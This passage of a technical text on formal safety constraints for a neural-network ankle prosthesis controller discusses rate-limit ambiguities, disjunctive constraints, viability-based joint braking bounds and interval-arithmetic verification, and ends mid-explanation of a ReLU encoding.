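A rate limit on a network's output may not limit how fast the commands sent to the motor change. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design for the same kind of prosthesis, in which the policy outputs a plan of thirty future ankle angles and neighbouring angles in the plan may differ by at most 5 degrees. A single run produces all the angles, so the limit can be written without the previous command. However, only the first angle of each plan goes to the motor controller. If one plan starts at 4 degrees and the next at 12, both plans can satisfy the limit while the commanded angle jumps by 8 degrees. The rate stayed within the limit in the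 paper's walking test, but the condition does not guarantee this.

### Why the conditional constraint is an "or"

An "if ... then" statement is true when the condition fails or the consequence holds. The posture limit is therefore the same as

$$\varphi < -2 \ \text{ or }\ \varphi > -0.5 \ \text{ or }\ y \le 1 \ \text{ or }\ y \ge 3 .$$

Each part is a linear inequality, and the difficulty comes from joining them with "or". The global bound joins its two inequalities with "and", so the permitted commands form a single interval. That set is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. With the thigh at −1, the conditional constraint splits the permitted commands into two separate sets. Commands of 1 and 3 are permitted, but 2, which lies between them, is not.

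This causes a problem for a learned controller. Suppose the demonstrations include two nearly identical moments with the thigh at −1, one with the ankle at 0.5 degrees and one with it at 3.5, both of which are permitted. A network trained to minimise its squared error will tend towards their average, 2 degrees, which is the worst command in the band. A filter that averages successive commands to remove noise can do the same.

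An optimisation program that has to respect the limit must also choose a side for every sample with the thigh in range. The standard way to express this choice uses a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1:

$$y \le 1 + Mb, \qquad y \ge 3 - M(1 - b) .$$

When $b = 0$, the first inequality requires $y \le 1$ and the second has no effect, provided $M$ is large enough. When $b = 1$, the second requires $y \ge 3$ and the first has no effect. If the global bound already keeps $y$ between −14 and 24, $M = 23$ is large enough. Each such sample adds a two-way choice, so a hundred samples allow $2^{100}$ combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but the problem is still much harder than one with a convex limit.

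The "if" in the predicate causes less trouble than the gap in the permitted commands. A designer could remove the "if" by restricting $X_r$ to readings with the thigh between −2 and −0.5 degrees, which gives an equivalent claim, but the gap would remain.

### Formal statements that are still ambiguous

Two engineers can build different things from the same formula. In the prosthesis papers, the formula for the rate bound limits the change from one sample to the next, but Majd and colleagues give $\Delta$ as 1.5 and 2 "deg/s". Because the sensors take 100 readings a second, the limit is a hundred times looser if $\Delta$ is read as degrees per sample than if it is read as degrees per second.

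| Interpretation of $\Delta = 2$ | Largest change per sample | Largest change per second | Time to cross the range of −14 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees per second | 0.02 degrees | 2 degrees | 19 seconds |
| Degrees per sample | 2 degrees | 200 degrees | 0.19 seconds |

The per-sample interpretation is much more plausible. In ordinary walking, the ankle turns through about 30 degrees within a stride of about a second. Mentiplay, in *Lower limb angular velocity during walking at various speeds*, found that the ankle turns fastest at push-off and that this peak increases with walking speed. A command limited to 2 degrees per second would make the foot almost rigid, yet Majd and colleagues report that their network still followed the natural ankle angle closely with the limit in place.

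The group's 2024 paper, by Majd and colleagues, does not clear this up, because it also limits the difference between consecutive angles to 5 and labels that limit "deg/s".

The limit the software enforced also can't be determined from plausibility. It depends on whether the experiment's code divides the difference by the sampling interval and whether it rescales the angles first. A later public package for the same repair method, *NNRepLayer* by DaitTan, does not show this, because its documented demonstration uses a simple geometric transformation, not the prosthesis. The limit was probably 2 degrees per sample, but only the code for the prosthesis experiment could confirm it.

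A designer can avoid the problem by writing the sampling interval $T$ into the limit:

$$\frac{|y(t) - y(t-1)|}{T} \le 200 \text{ degrees per second}, \qquad T = 0.01 \text{ seconds}.$$

This version also allows the same speed if the hardware changes. If a new model of the ankle sent 200 commands a second, a limit of 2 degrees per sample would allow 400 degrees per second, even though nobody had decided to relax it.

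The edge of the forbidden band is also ambiguous. Majd and colleagues define the region to avoid as a box that includes ankle angles of exactly 1 and 3 degrees, but their formula for the limit permits both. The formula is the better guide, so the forbidden commands are those strictly between 1 and 3. Optimisation programs work with "less than or equal to", not "strictly less than". Also, if 1 and 3 were forbidden, a command of 2 would have no nearest permitted value, because for any value just below 1 there would be another slightly closer to 2. The violation degree would then have to be the distance to a forbidden value.

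Whether the band's edges are allowed matters when the limits apply together, even though the difference between 1 degree and 0.9999 is negligible at the ankle. With a rate bound of 2 degrees per sample, a command can go from 1 to 3 degrees in one step. If the edges were forbidden, every crossing would need a jump of more than 2 degrees, so the command would be stuck on one side of the band for as long as the thigh stayed in range.

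Networks run on numbers of limited precision, but verifiers often treat the arithmetic as exact. Roy and colleagues note that the first version of VNN-LIB gave users no way to specify which kind of number they meant. A proof that the exact output never exceeds 24 does not rule out a computed output of 24.00001. That excess would not hurt anyone, but it would make the claim about the running program false. Proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 23.99, easily prevents this.

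The network receives ten readings of the thigh angle, so the limit has to specify which one it applies to, presumably the latest. The sensor measures the thigh's tilt relative to the world, not the bend of the hip. Someone leaning forward can have the same thigh tilt as someone standing upright but a quite different hip angle, which matters if a doctor chose the limit to protect the hip. The limit also applies only when the sensor takes a reading. Its range of thigh angles is 1.5 degrees wide, so a thigh turning faster than 150 degrees per second can pass through it between two readings without triggering the limit.

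Majd and colleagues use the same symbol for two ankle angles, the one measured in the healthy walker and the target sent to the prosthesis. A poster by Majd, Fainekos and Ben Amor, *Enhancing Neural Networks for Safety in Robot Learning*, is clearer because it labels the thigh and shin angles "state" and the ankle angle "control". Limits in this form restrict the commanded angle, which may differ from the joint's actual angle.

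### When no command is permitted

Limits that make sense separately can be impossible to meet together. Suppose the last command was 2 degrees, the rate bound is 0.8 degrees per step, and the thigh has just entered the range where the conditional constraint applies. That constraint now requires a command of at most 1 degree or at least 3, but the rate bound permits only 1.2 to 2.8, so the policy must break at least one of the limits. A command of 1.2 is 0.2 degrees inside the forbidden band, while a command of 1 changes the angle by 0.2 degrees too much.

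If the last command was $p$, a conflict arises when $|p - 2| < 1 - \Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.8$, this happens only if $p$ is between 1.8 and 2.2. If the bound $\Delta$ is 1 degree per step or more, it never happens.

Whether the prosthesis limits are compatible therefore depends on the units of the rate bound. If the tested values of 1.5 and 2 are in degrees per sample, a permitted command always exists when the thigh enters the range. If they are in degrees per second, a bound of 2 allows a change of only 0.02 degrees per sample, and the limits conflict for any previous command between 1.02 and 2.98, which is nearly the whole band. Majd and colleagues tested the limits in separate experiments, so this conflict could not have arisen.

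The policy can always satisfy both the global bound and the rate bound if its last command was between −14 and 24 degrees, because it can repeat that command. The two bounds can conflict only if the policy starts from a value outside that range, for instance when it takes over from another controller. The conditional constraint is different because the wearer's thigh switches it on, so it can suddenly forbid a command that was allowed a hundredth of a second earlier.

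Designers can look for such conflicts before training a network by checking that for every $x$ in $X_r$ there is at least one $y$ for which $\Psi(y, x)$ is true. This check involves only the limits and the input set. Skipping it can waste a lot of effort, because no retraining or adjustment will make a network satisfy an impossible condition.

If the limits conflict, one option is to rank them. A clinician might decide that a slightly abrupt movement is better than a harmful posture, and so allow the controller to exceed the rate bound. Another option is to remove the conflicting inputs from $X_r$. This makes the claim provable, but the claim no longer covers those inputs, so someone has to show separately that the device never encounters them.

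In this example, it is better to act one step earlier, by adding a limit that forbids commands between 1.8 and 2.2 degrees whenever the thigh is about to enter its range. Leaving that narrower band takes a change of at most 0.2 degrees, well within the rate bound, and on the next step the policy can reach 1 or 3. The network receives the thigh's angle and its speed $\dot\varphi$, so the next thigh angle can be forecast simply as $\varphi + T\dot\varphi$, which keeps the new limit an "or" of linear inequalities. The forecast will sometimes be wrong if the wearer moves suddenly. With a bound of 0.02 degrees per step, the policy would need about half a second of warning instead of a hundredth, and predicting a person's thigh angle to within a degree or so that far ahead is much harder.

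### Limits that involve time

Some limits apply to a stretch of time rather than a single command. For example, a designer might accept ankle targets above 20 degrees for a moment but not want the policy to hold the foot there. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such limits. *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes how STL combines simple predicates on a signal, such as $y \le 20$, using "and", "or", "not" and three operators for time: "always" ($\square$), "eventually" ($\lozenge$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$).

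The operators can carry time intervals. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives the example of a path that must pass through region A between 2 and 4 seconds and avoid region B from 2 to 8 seconds. The first requirement uses "eventually" and the second uses "always".

For the ankle, a limit on holding the foot above 20 degrees during a walk of $D$ seconds could be

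$$\square_{[0,\,D]}\ \lozenge_{[0,\,0.3]}\ (y \le 20) .$$

At every moment of the walk, the command must either be at or below 20 degrees or get there within 0.3 seconds. At 100 commands a second, this window covers 31 commands, counting both ends. The limit is broken only if 31 commands in a row are above 20 degrees, so a single command of 22 degrees is allowed. These figures are only for illustration.

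A condition on a single output can express this limit only if the network's input includes enough past commands. The network with 50 inputs receives its last 10 commands, which with the current one cover a tenth of a second. A limit on 31 successive commands would require the last 30 as inputs.

STL also measures how well a signal satisfies a formula, using a number called the robustness degree. For the global bound, the robustness of a single command is $\min(24 - y,\ y + 14)$. A command of 31 scores −7, which matches its violation degree of 7. A command of 10 scores 14, its distance from the nearer limit, whereas its violation degree is zero. "Always" takes the lowest score over its interval and "eventually" takes the highest. If the command stays at 20.5 or higher for 0.3 seconds, the time limit above has a robustness of −0.5 or less.

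When a robot can't satisfy a formula, a planner can use this score to find the least bad option, as *Robust-Locomotion-by-Logic* (2024) describes for a two-legged robot on disturbed ground. The score for two limits joined by "and" is the lower of their separate scores, so in the conflict at 2 degrees, the best available command is 1.1 or 2.9. Either one breaks both limits by 0.1 degrees instead of breaking one of them by 0.2. Whether that is safer for the wearer is a medical question. The calculation treats 0.1 degrees of excess movement and 0.1 degrees of forbidden posture as equally bad, and nothing in the formula justifies this.

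The constants in a formula can also come from data. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a version of STL with adjustable thresholds and time intervals, and a program infers suitable ranges for them from expert demonstrations on a four-legged robot. The same approach could replace the illustrative 20 degrees and 0.3 seconds with values from recordings of healthy walking. Those values would describe normal walking and so help detect unusual commands, but they could not be used to determine when an unusual command becomes harmful.

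## From a limit on commands to a limit on the joint angle

The range of −14 to 24 degrees restricts the target angle that the policy sends to the PD controller. But the wearer is affected by the joint's actual angle, which can leave this range even when the target stays within it.

### How the joint gets past its target

The first term of the PD rule acts like a spring, so the foot can swing past its target as a weight on a spring swings past its resting point. Some illustrative numbers show by how much. Suppose that each degree between joint and target accelerates the foot by 100 degrees per second squared, and that each degree per second of speed slows it by 10 degrees per second squared:

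$$\ddot\theta = 100(\theta^* - \theta) - 10\,\dot\theta .$$

If the foot is at rest at 14 degrees and the target jumps to 24, the joint reaches 25.6 degrees about a third of a second later. Doubling the damping from 10 to 20 removes this overshoot, but only for a foot that starts from rest. If the foot passes 18 degrees at 120 degrees per second with the target at 24, it peaks at 28.2 degrees with the weaker damping and still reaches 24.8 with the stronger.

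A steady push can also move the joint out of range. Suppose the wearer's push alone would accelerate the foot at 200 degrees per second squared. The spring term cancels this push when the joint is 2 degrees past its target, so with a target of 24 degrees the joint settles at 26. A stiffer controller would reduce the gap but also make the ankle harder for the wearer to bend. *Torque Control with Joints Position and Velocity Limits Avoidance* (2023) similarly notes that planning a robot arm's path within the limits does not keep a joint within them if the joint starts off that path or something disturbs it.

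In walking robots, the target angle is often a way of setting the torque rather than a position the joint is meant to reach. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that the joints of a robot with a typical learned policy never reach their targets during the motion. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) explains that such a policy trains with the PD controller in the loop, so it learns their combined effect. It might send a target of 30 degrees to push a loaded joint from 10 to 15. Capping the target at 24 would then weaken the push without preventing any excessive angle. The ankle policy learned from recorded ankle angles, so its targets should be closer to real positions, but its PD controller converts targets to torque in the same way.

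Other parts of the device also affect how the joint responds to a command. The squat-assisting exoskeleton in *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance* (2021) smooths the policy's targets, converts them to torques with a PD rule and caps the torques at a fixed maximum. The cap protects the wearer from a violent push, but it also limits how hard the motor can brake, so lowering it can make it harder to keep the joint within its angle limit.

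The powered ankle in *Control of Powered Ankle-Foot Prostheses on Compliant Terrain* (2025) has a spring between the motor and the foot. It needs separate sensors for the motor's position and the ankle's angle, because the two differ whenever the spring is under load. Even perfect control of the motor would not determine the ankle's angle, so a joint limit has to specify which sensor it refers to.

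### An ankle in range, whoever drives it

Majd and colleagues wanted the ankle to stay in range "regardless of whether it is driven by the human or the robot". This is difficult because the device's parallel spring lets the wearer's weight move the joint, and their constraint applies only to the network's output.

With that constraint, the target is at most 24 degrees, so if the joint has passed 24 and is still moving outwards, both terms of the PD rule push it back, whereas a target of 60 would make the motor help drive it further out. But the resistance is weak close to the limit. With the illustrative numbers and a target of 24, one degree of excess produces a return push of only 100 degrees per second squared, half of the wearer's push in the example.

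A constraint on this network could not have achieved the full aim, because the network's forty inputs do not include the ankle's angle. If the forty readings are the same when the ankle is at 10 degrees and when it is at 23 degrees and moving fast, the network sends the same command in both cases, and a predicate $\Psi(y, x)$ on its inputs and output cannot distinguish them. The fifty-input version adds the last ten commands but still lacks the measured angle.

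The published plot from the ten-minute walking test shows the command staying in range but omits the measured ankle angle, so readers cannot tell from it whether the stated aim was met.

### Invariant sets and viable states

Keeping a joint within its limits over time requires accounting for its speed as well as its angle. A joint at 23 degrees is safe if it is still, but it may be about to pass the upper limit of 24 degrees if it is moving quickly towards it. For one joint, the relevant part of the state is the pair $(q, v)$, where $q$ is the joint's angle (the $\theta$ of the PD rule) and $v$ is its speed, positive towards the upper limit. A state is allowed if $q$ is between $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$, here −14 and 24 degrees.

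An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The set of all allowed states is not invariant, because a joint at 24 degrees that is still moving outwards leaves it at once. To guarantee the limit, a designer has to find a smaller invariant set of allowed states. If the device starts inside that set, the joint always stays in range.

Whether a set is invariant depends on the policy, so it is often easier to begin with what the device could do under the best possible control. A state is viable if some permitted sequence of commands can keep the device within all its limits forever, starting from that state. The viability kernel is the set of all viable states. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) gives an equivalent definition and computes the kernel for a drone.

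Viability means only that some sequence of commands would keep the joint within its limit, so a poor policy can start from a viable state and still break the limit. But if the controller always chooses a command that leads to another viable state, the viability kernel becomes an invariant set of the closed loop. The controller then needs to check only the next state, because every viable state has, by definition, a sequence of commands that keeps the joint within its limit from there on.

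### The braking condition

For a single joint with a fixed greatest deceleration $a$, the viable states have a simple formula. A joint moving at speed $v$ that brakes as hard as it can has speed $v - at$ after time $t$, so it stops after $v/a$ seconds. In that time it travels

$$v\cdot\frac{v}{a} - \frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{v}{a}\right)^2 = \frac{v^2}{2a} .$$

The joint stays in range if this distance is no more than the distance left to the limit:

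$$v^2 \le 2a\,(q_{\max} - q) .$$

A joint moving toward its lower limit must satisfy $v^2 \le 2a\,(q - q_{\min})$. This condition and the matching one for the upper limit also test viability exactly, because if the hardest braking can't stop the joint before it passes a limit, no other command can.

Suppose a joint with an upper limit of 24 degrees is at 18 degrees and moving towards the limit at 120 degrees per second. If its greatest deceleration is 1,000 degrees per second squared, it needs $120^2/2000 = 7.2$ degrees to stop, but only 6 remain. Even at maximum deceleration, it will cross the limit 71 milliseconds later, still moving at 49 degrees per second, and stop at 25.2 degrees. The joint will therefore exceed the limit whatever the policy does next, even though its current angle and a target of, say, 20 degrees are both within bounds.

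The highest safe speed at 18 degrees is $\sqrt{2 \times 1000 \times 6}$, or about 110 degrees per second. It falls to 63 at 22 degrees and to 32 at 23.5. A joint travelling at 120 degrees per second would have to start braking before it passed 16.8 degrees.

The safe speed is lower if the wearer pushes against the braking or if braking starts late. If the wearer's push removes 200 of the 1,000 degrees per second squared of deceleration, the safe speed at 18 degrees falls to about 98 degrees per second. At 120 degrees per second, the joint travels another 1.2 degrees during a single 10-millisecond control step before a new command takes effect. If braking starts one step late, the joint's speed $v$ has to satisfy $vT + v^2/2a \le 6$, where $T$ is the length of the step.

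| Situation, with the joint at 18 degrees | Highest safe speed, in degrees per second |
|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 110 |
| Wearer's push removes 200 of the deceleration | 98 |
| Full braking one step late | 100 |
| Both | 90 |

Limits on the command do not enforce this condition. A rate bound of 2 degrees per sample lets the target climb at 200 degrees per second to 24 degrees and then stop instantly. A joint that followed it closely would need 20 degrees of travel to stop, so it would have to start braking at 4 degrees, while the target was still climbing.

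A fixed value for $a$ is a simplification. The same motor torque stops a free foot much sooner than a foot that is carrying the wearer, so a designer who wants one value for the whole stride has to use the lowest. The parallel spring also changes the deceleration as the joint moves. If the deceleration available at angle $s$ is $a(s)$, the condition becomes

$$v^2 \le 2\int_q^{q_{\max}} a(s)\,ds .$$

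If the deceleration added by the spring rises evenly from zero at 18 degrees to 400 degrees per second squared at 24, it averages 200. This raises the safe speed at 18 degrees from 110 to 120 degrees per second, so the joint in the example could just stop in time. A spring that pushed outwards over the same range would lower the safe speed.

### Exact bounds for a controller that acts in steps

A digital controller chooses a command, holds it for one step and then chooses again. In *Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators* (2018), Andrea Del Prete worked out exactly which accelerations such a controller may choose. If it holds acceleration $u$ for a step of length $T$, the next state is

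$$q^+ = q + Tv + \tfrac12 T^2u, \qquad v^+ = v + Tu .$$

A rule that only requires $u$ to keep $q^+$ below the limit does not restrict acceleration until it is too late for the joint to stop in time. With steps of 10 milliseconds, at 18 degrees and 120 degrees per second, the rule permits accelerations of up to 96,000 degrees per second squared, which is no restriction. At 23.5 degrees and 100 degrees per second, it requires a deceleration of at least 10,000 degrees per second squared, ten times what the joint can manage.

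In *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, Zanolli and Del Prete (2023) review earlier attempts to repair this rule. Some put a larger $T$ into the formula so that the controller slows the joint earlier, but this does not guarantee that a permitted acceleration always exists. Others reduced the speed limit linearly as the joint neared its end of travel, without accounting for the maximum deceleration. A method from 2009 aimed at a formal guarantee but could still produce conflicts between the speed and acceleration limits. A later method removed these conflicts by being stricter than necessary. Zanolli and Del Prete also reject control barrier functions, a general tool for keeping a system inside a safe set, because these do not by themselves resolve such conflicts.

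Del Prete instead requires the next state to be viable, so $q^+$ and $v^+$ have to satisfy the braking condition:

$$v + Tu \le \sqrt{2a\left(q_{\max} - q - Tv - \tfrac12T^2u\right)} .$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in $u$, which a computer can solve in a handful of operations. The method combines the result with three other bounds: the greatest acceleration of the joint, the speed limit at the end of the step, and the position limit throughout the step. The last is necessary because a joint can leave its range and return between two steps. The controller may use any acceleration that satisfies all four. For the ankle at 18 degrees, with the same numbers as before and no separate speed limit, the highest permitted accelerations are:

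| Speed, in degrees per second | Highest permitted acceleration, in degrees per second squared |
|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 (the joint's maximum) |
| 100 | 0 |
| 109.5 | −1,000 (full braking) |
| 120 | None |

At 100 degrees per second, the joint may coast for one more step and then must brake as hard as it can. This matches the safe speed for braking that starts one step late.

The bounds are exact in that they exclude only accelerations that would make a later violation unavoidable. Even small approximations matter at the edge of the viable states. The documentation of TSID, a robot-control library, omits the term $\tfrac12T^2u$ from its summary of the braking inequality. At 109.5 degrees per second, this version would require a deceleration of 1,050, which the joint cannot produce, even though the state is viable.

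The exactness depends on the maximum acceleration being constant, the joint holding the chosen acceleration throughout the step, and nothing disturbing the joint. Del Prete also extended the method to robots whose controllers set torques and validated it in simulation.

The ankle policy sends target angles, so these bounds must be converted into limits on the target angle. In the illustrative PD loop, the acceleration is $100(\theta^* - q) - 10v$. At 18 degrees and 100 degrees per second, $u \le 0$ requires $\theta^* \le 28$. At the same angle and 109.5 degrees per second, $u \le -1000$ requires $\theta^*$ to be at most about 19. The fixed limit of 24 is stricter than necessary in the first case and too loose in the second. A limit on the command can protect the joint, but only if it changes with the joint's angle and speed.

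Even this translation is approximate. Motor controllers usually run faster than the policy, as *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* notes, so the acceleration changes within each policy step instead of staying constant.

### Allowing for a push

Zanolli and Del Prete extended the bounds to joints that something disturbs. They add an unknown acceleration $w$ to the commanded one and assume only that it never exceeds a known size $\bar w$ in either direction. In the worst case, the disturbance works against the brakes the whole time, so the condition becomes

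$$v \le \sqrt{2(a - \bar w)(q_{\max} - q)} .$$

This calculation gives the safe speed of 98 degrees per second in the first table. The modified algorithm computes the braking bound with $a - \bar w$ in place of $a$, then subtracts $\bar w$ from the highest permitted acceleration as a margin against a push during the current step.

When a controller acts in steps, a joint that stops at its limit in the middle of a step keeps accelerating backwards until the step ends. The formula is valid for such a controller only if the joint's range is wide enough to absorb this rebound. With $\bar w = 200$ and steps of 10 milliseconds, the ankle needs a range of 0.15 degrees and has 38 degrees.

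The more important condition is that $\bar w$ may be at most a third of $a$. Zanolli and Del Prete say the method could be extended to larger disturbances, but do not think this is necessary in practice. That seems reasonable for a robot arm on a factory floor. They have in mind disturbances from errors in the robot's model, sensor noise and communication delays. They show how to convert sensor noise into an equivalent disturbance under PD control. With the illustrative gains, an error of half a degree in the angle and 5 degrees per second in the speed is equivalent to a disturbance of $100 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 5 = 100$ degrees per second squared.

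For a prosthesis, the largest disturbance is likely to be the wearer. Putting full weight on the front of the foot may well accelerate the joint by more than 333 degrees per second squared, a third of the ankle's deceleration. If the push is stronger than the motor's maximum braking, no state is viable, because a long enough push will carry the joint past its limit from anywhere in the range. This is the main obstacle to Majd and colleagues' aim. A guarantee for the joint can hold only up to a stated maximum push, beyond which only the end stops can hold the joint.

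Zanolli and Del Prete tested their method in simulation, using long time steps of 50 or 100 milliseconds to make violations easy to see. In one test, they commanded a joint of a Baxter robot arm, modeled with six moving joints, to move half a radian (about 29 degrees) past its limit while a disturbance of the maximum permitted size acted on every joint. Under the obvious rule, the joint exceeded both its speed limit and its position limit. It also exceeded both under the 2018 bounds, though the position error was smaller. Under the new bounds, it stayed within both limits, but its acceleration oscillated more than under either alternative.

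Oscillation is a more serious drawback on a leg than on an arm bolted to a table, because the wearer would feel the ankle shake. The joint oscillates because the bounds change sharply with speed. In the ankle example, the highest permitted acceleration goes from full acceleration to full braking as the speed rises from 90 to 110 degrees per second, and a single time step at full acceleration raises the speed by half of that range. Calculating the bounds with a $T$ larger than the real time step smooths the motion, but the joint then brakes earlier than necessary.

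All of this treats each joint separately. When a robot has several joints and the limits are on its torques, one joint's motion affects how fast the others can slow down, so there is no simple formula for the viability kernel. *VBOC* (2023) uses optimal control to find points on the kernel's boundary and trains a neural network to approximate it. It also proves that if a state is viable, the same posture at a lower speed is viable too. The proof assumes that the robot is strong enough to hold itself up against gravity in every posture. A prosthesis that carries more weight than its motor can support does not meet this assumption, so slowing it down is not always safe.

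### Pushing a real robot towards its limits

Zizhe Zhang, Yicong Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, tested these ideas on a real arm while people pushed it. They started with a passive controller, one that never gives out more energy than it has taken in or had stored. Such controllers behave well when a person touches the robot, but they usually cannot keep the joints within their limits.

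The method first computes Del Prete's acceleration bounds for each joint, then converts them into torque bounds using a model of the arm's mass and forces. An optimisation program then picks the torques within those bounds that are closest to the ones the passive controller commanded. Similar constraints stop the arm from hitting itself or nearby objects. For these, Zhang and colleagues count a state as safe if the arm can brake to a halt without a collision.

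In tests of the method, a Franka arm with seven joints resisted when someone pushed it towards an obstacle, and stopped before contact. Nobody could push it past the self-collision boundary, which keeps the arm from hitting itself. This comes closer than the prosthesis experiment to showing that a limit holds whoever drives the robot. However, the demonstrations concerned collisions more than joint limits, and the paper does not report how hard people pushed. The self-collision boundary is also not proven to be correct, because it comes from a network that classified 99.27 per cent of test states correctly.

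In simulation with all the constraints on, the controller ran about 155 times a second, compared with 66 for an earlier method. A similar controller could therefore be fast enough for an ankle that needs 100 commands a second. The bigger problem would be that the method assumes an accurate model of the robot's dynamics, which on a prosthesis include the person wearing it.

Staying passive can also conflict with enforcing the limit. According to the description of the experiments, the arm stayed passive as it resisted the push, but the paper's analysis establishes this only when a certain inequality holds. Otherwise, the robot loses passivity and becomes stiff to enforce the limit. To a wearer, an ankle that did this might feel much like one hitting an end stop.

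### Brakes that weaken at speed

All these bounds assume that the motor can deliver a certain deceleration. Lingwei Zhang, Jiaming Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VRA*, show that an electric motor often cannot deliver it, because its supply voltage is limited. A spinning motor generates a voltage that rises with its speed. The braking current adds a further voltage, roughly proportional to speed times current. When the two voltages together use up the supply voltage, the motor brakes weakly at first and more strongly as it slows down.

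This pattern undermines the braking condition where it matters most. Suppose the ankle can decelerate at 1,000 degrees per second squared below 80 degrees per second, but only at 700 above that speed. A joint at 18 degrees moving at 109.5 degrees per second needs 4 degrees to slow to 80 degrees per second and another 3.2 to stop, so it ends at 25.2 degrees. A designer who assumed a deceleration of 1,000 throughout would wrongly judge that starting speed to be just safe. The highest safe speed at 18 degrees is about 102 degrees per second.

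*VRA*'s remedy is to calculate, at every step, which motor currents the available voltage allows. The method converts these into a range of achievable accelerations, then applies the position limits using the achievable deceleration instead of a constant. In tests on a single motor that braked hard near its limits, with a 10-millisecond calculation step, the torque fluctuated by 1.5 Nm (root-mean-square). With Del Prete's bounds and a constant deceleration, it fluctuated by 3.9 Nm when the constant was cautious and 4.2 Nm when it was aggressive.

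The researchers then ran both methods on a four-legged robot whose learned controller had no information about the joint limits. In a jump on two legs, both methods worked with a 10-millisecond calculation step, although the joints oscillated. With a 50-millisecond step, the robot became unstable and failed under the constant bounds but completed the jump under the new ones. In another test, the robot had to stand on two legs while moving its upper limbs. The constant-bound method caused strong oscillations even at its best setting, and the robot failed the task.

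These failures matter for worn devices because the component meant to keep joints within their limits made the robot unstable. On a prosthesis, a similar component might keep the ankle in range but make the wearer fall.

*VRA* makes the acceleration bounds realistic so that other methods can build on them. Lingwei Zhang and colleagues say that it does not by itself guarantee that a joint stays in range. It also needs calibrated values for the motor and the joint, and it does not yet cover overheating or strong external loads, such as the wearer's weight on an ankle prosthesis at every step.

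## What a guarantee covers: samples, regions, trajectories and probabilities

The braking condition is a formula, so an engineer can read off which angles and speeds it covers. With a trained network, the coverage is less obvious. Someone who calls an ankle policy "guaranteed to stay within its limits" could mean any of these four claims. The first three run from the weakest to the strongest, and the fourth is of a different kind:

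| The limit holds | What it takes to establish this |
|---|---|
| On every sample in a list | Running the network once on each sample |
| For every input within a distance ε of a listed sample | A proof for the neighbourhood of each sample |
| For every input in a set, such as the full range of every sensor | A proof for the whole set |
| At every moment of every trajectory that begins in a given set of states | A proof about the policy, motor, device and person together |

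The claim about trajectories concerns what the device does, not just what the network outputs. It is usually the hardest to prove, but it does not imply the claim about a whole set of inputs, because it can be true even if the network would send a bad command for readings that the closed loop never produces. Claims about probability allow some violations and rest on a different kind of evidence.

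### Listed samples and their neighbours

NNRepLayer, the repair method that Majd and colleagues applied to the ankle, guarantees that the limit holds for the samples supplied to it. They also measured the share of samples around which the global bound held for any simultaneous shifts of up to ε in the inputs. After one round of repair, the bound held around all the samples for ε = 0.5. For ε = 1, it held around 88 per cent of them after the second round and all of them after the third.

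The same ε applies to angles and speeds. If the inputs are in degrees and degrees per second, ε = 1 allows an error of up to 1 degree in the thigh's angle, which is noticeable, and up to 1 degree per second in its speed, which is much less than the difference between a stroll and a brisk walk.

Neighbourhoods also cover very little of a space with forty dimensions. Suppose each reading can vary over a range of 60 units. A neighbourhood with ε = 1 is 2 units wide in each dimension, so it fills $(2/60)^{40}$ of the space, or about one part in $10^{59}$. A million such neighbourhoods would fill only about one part in $10^{53}$. These figures exaggerate the problem, since most of the space consists of combinations of readings that no leg could produce. But the readings from a stumble probably also lie in the uncovered part.

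### Interval arithmetic

To cover a whole set of inputs, a verifier has to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and

$$h_1 = R(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = R(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 10(h_1 + h_2),$$

where $R$ is the ReLU. The limit to prove is $y \le 24$.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, one layer at a time. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. $h_2$ has the same range, so $y$ is at most 40. This bound is too loose to prove that $y$ stays within a limit of 24, although its true maximum is 20.

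The calculation overshoots because $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$, so they cannot both be 2 at once. The verifier tracks a separate range for each output, and those ranges don't record that both outputs depend on the same $x_2$.

Cutting the range of $x_2$ into pieces recovers some of this information. If $x_2$ lies between $a$ and $b$, then $h_1 \le 1 + b$ and $h_2 \le 1 - a$, so

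$$y \le 10\,(2 + b - a) .$$

With five pieces of width 0.4, the bound is 24 on every piece, which proves the limit. Four pieces of width 0.5 give a bound of 25, which does not. Cutting $x_1$ instead would not help, because the bound stays at 40 on any piece that contains $x_1 = 1$. The choice of cuts therefore matters, especially when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of the ankle policy's forty inputs would produce about a trillion pieces.

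### Sound and complete verifiers

Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning it never accepts a false limit, because the true output always lies inside the calculated range. A sound verifier is also complete if it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one.

Interval arithmetic is not complete. Without cuts, it gives a bound of 40, so the result is "unknown" both for a proposed limit of 24, which is true, and for a limit of 15, which is false because the input (1, 0) produces 20. Cutting strengthens the method but does not make it complete. The bound on the worst piece always exceeds 20 by ten times that piece's width in $x_2$, so no finite number of pieces can prove that $y \le 20$.

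### Encoding a ReLU exactly

An exact method describes each ReLU with inequalities and a switch. Let $z$ be the weighted sum that enters a unit, $h$ the unit's output, and $l$ and $u$ a lower and an upper bound on $z$, with $l < 0 < u$. Majd and colleagues use the encoding

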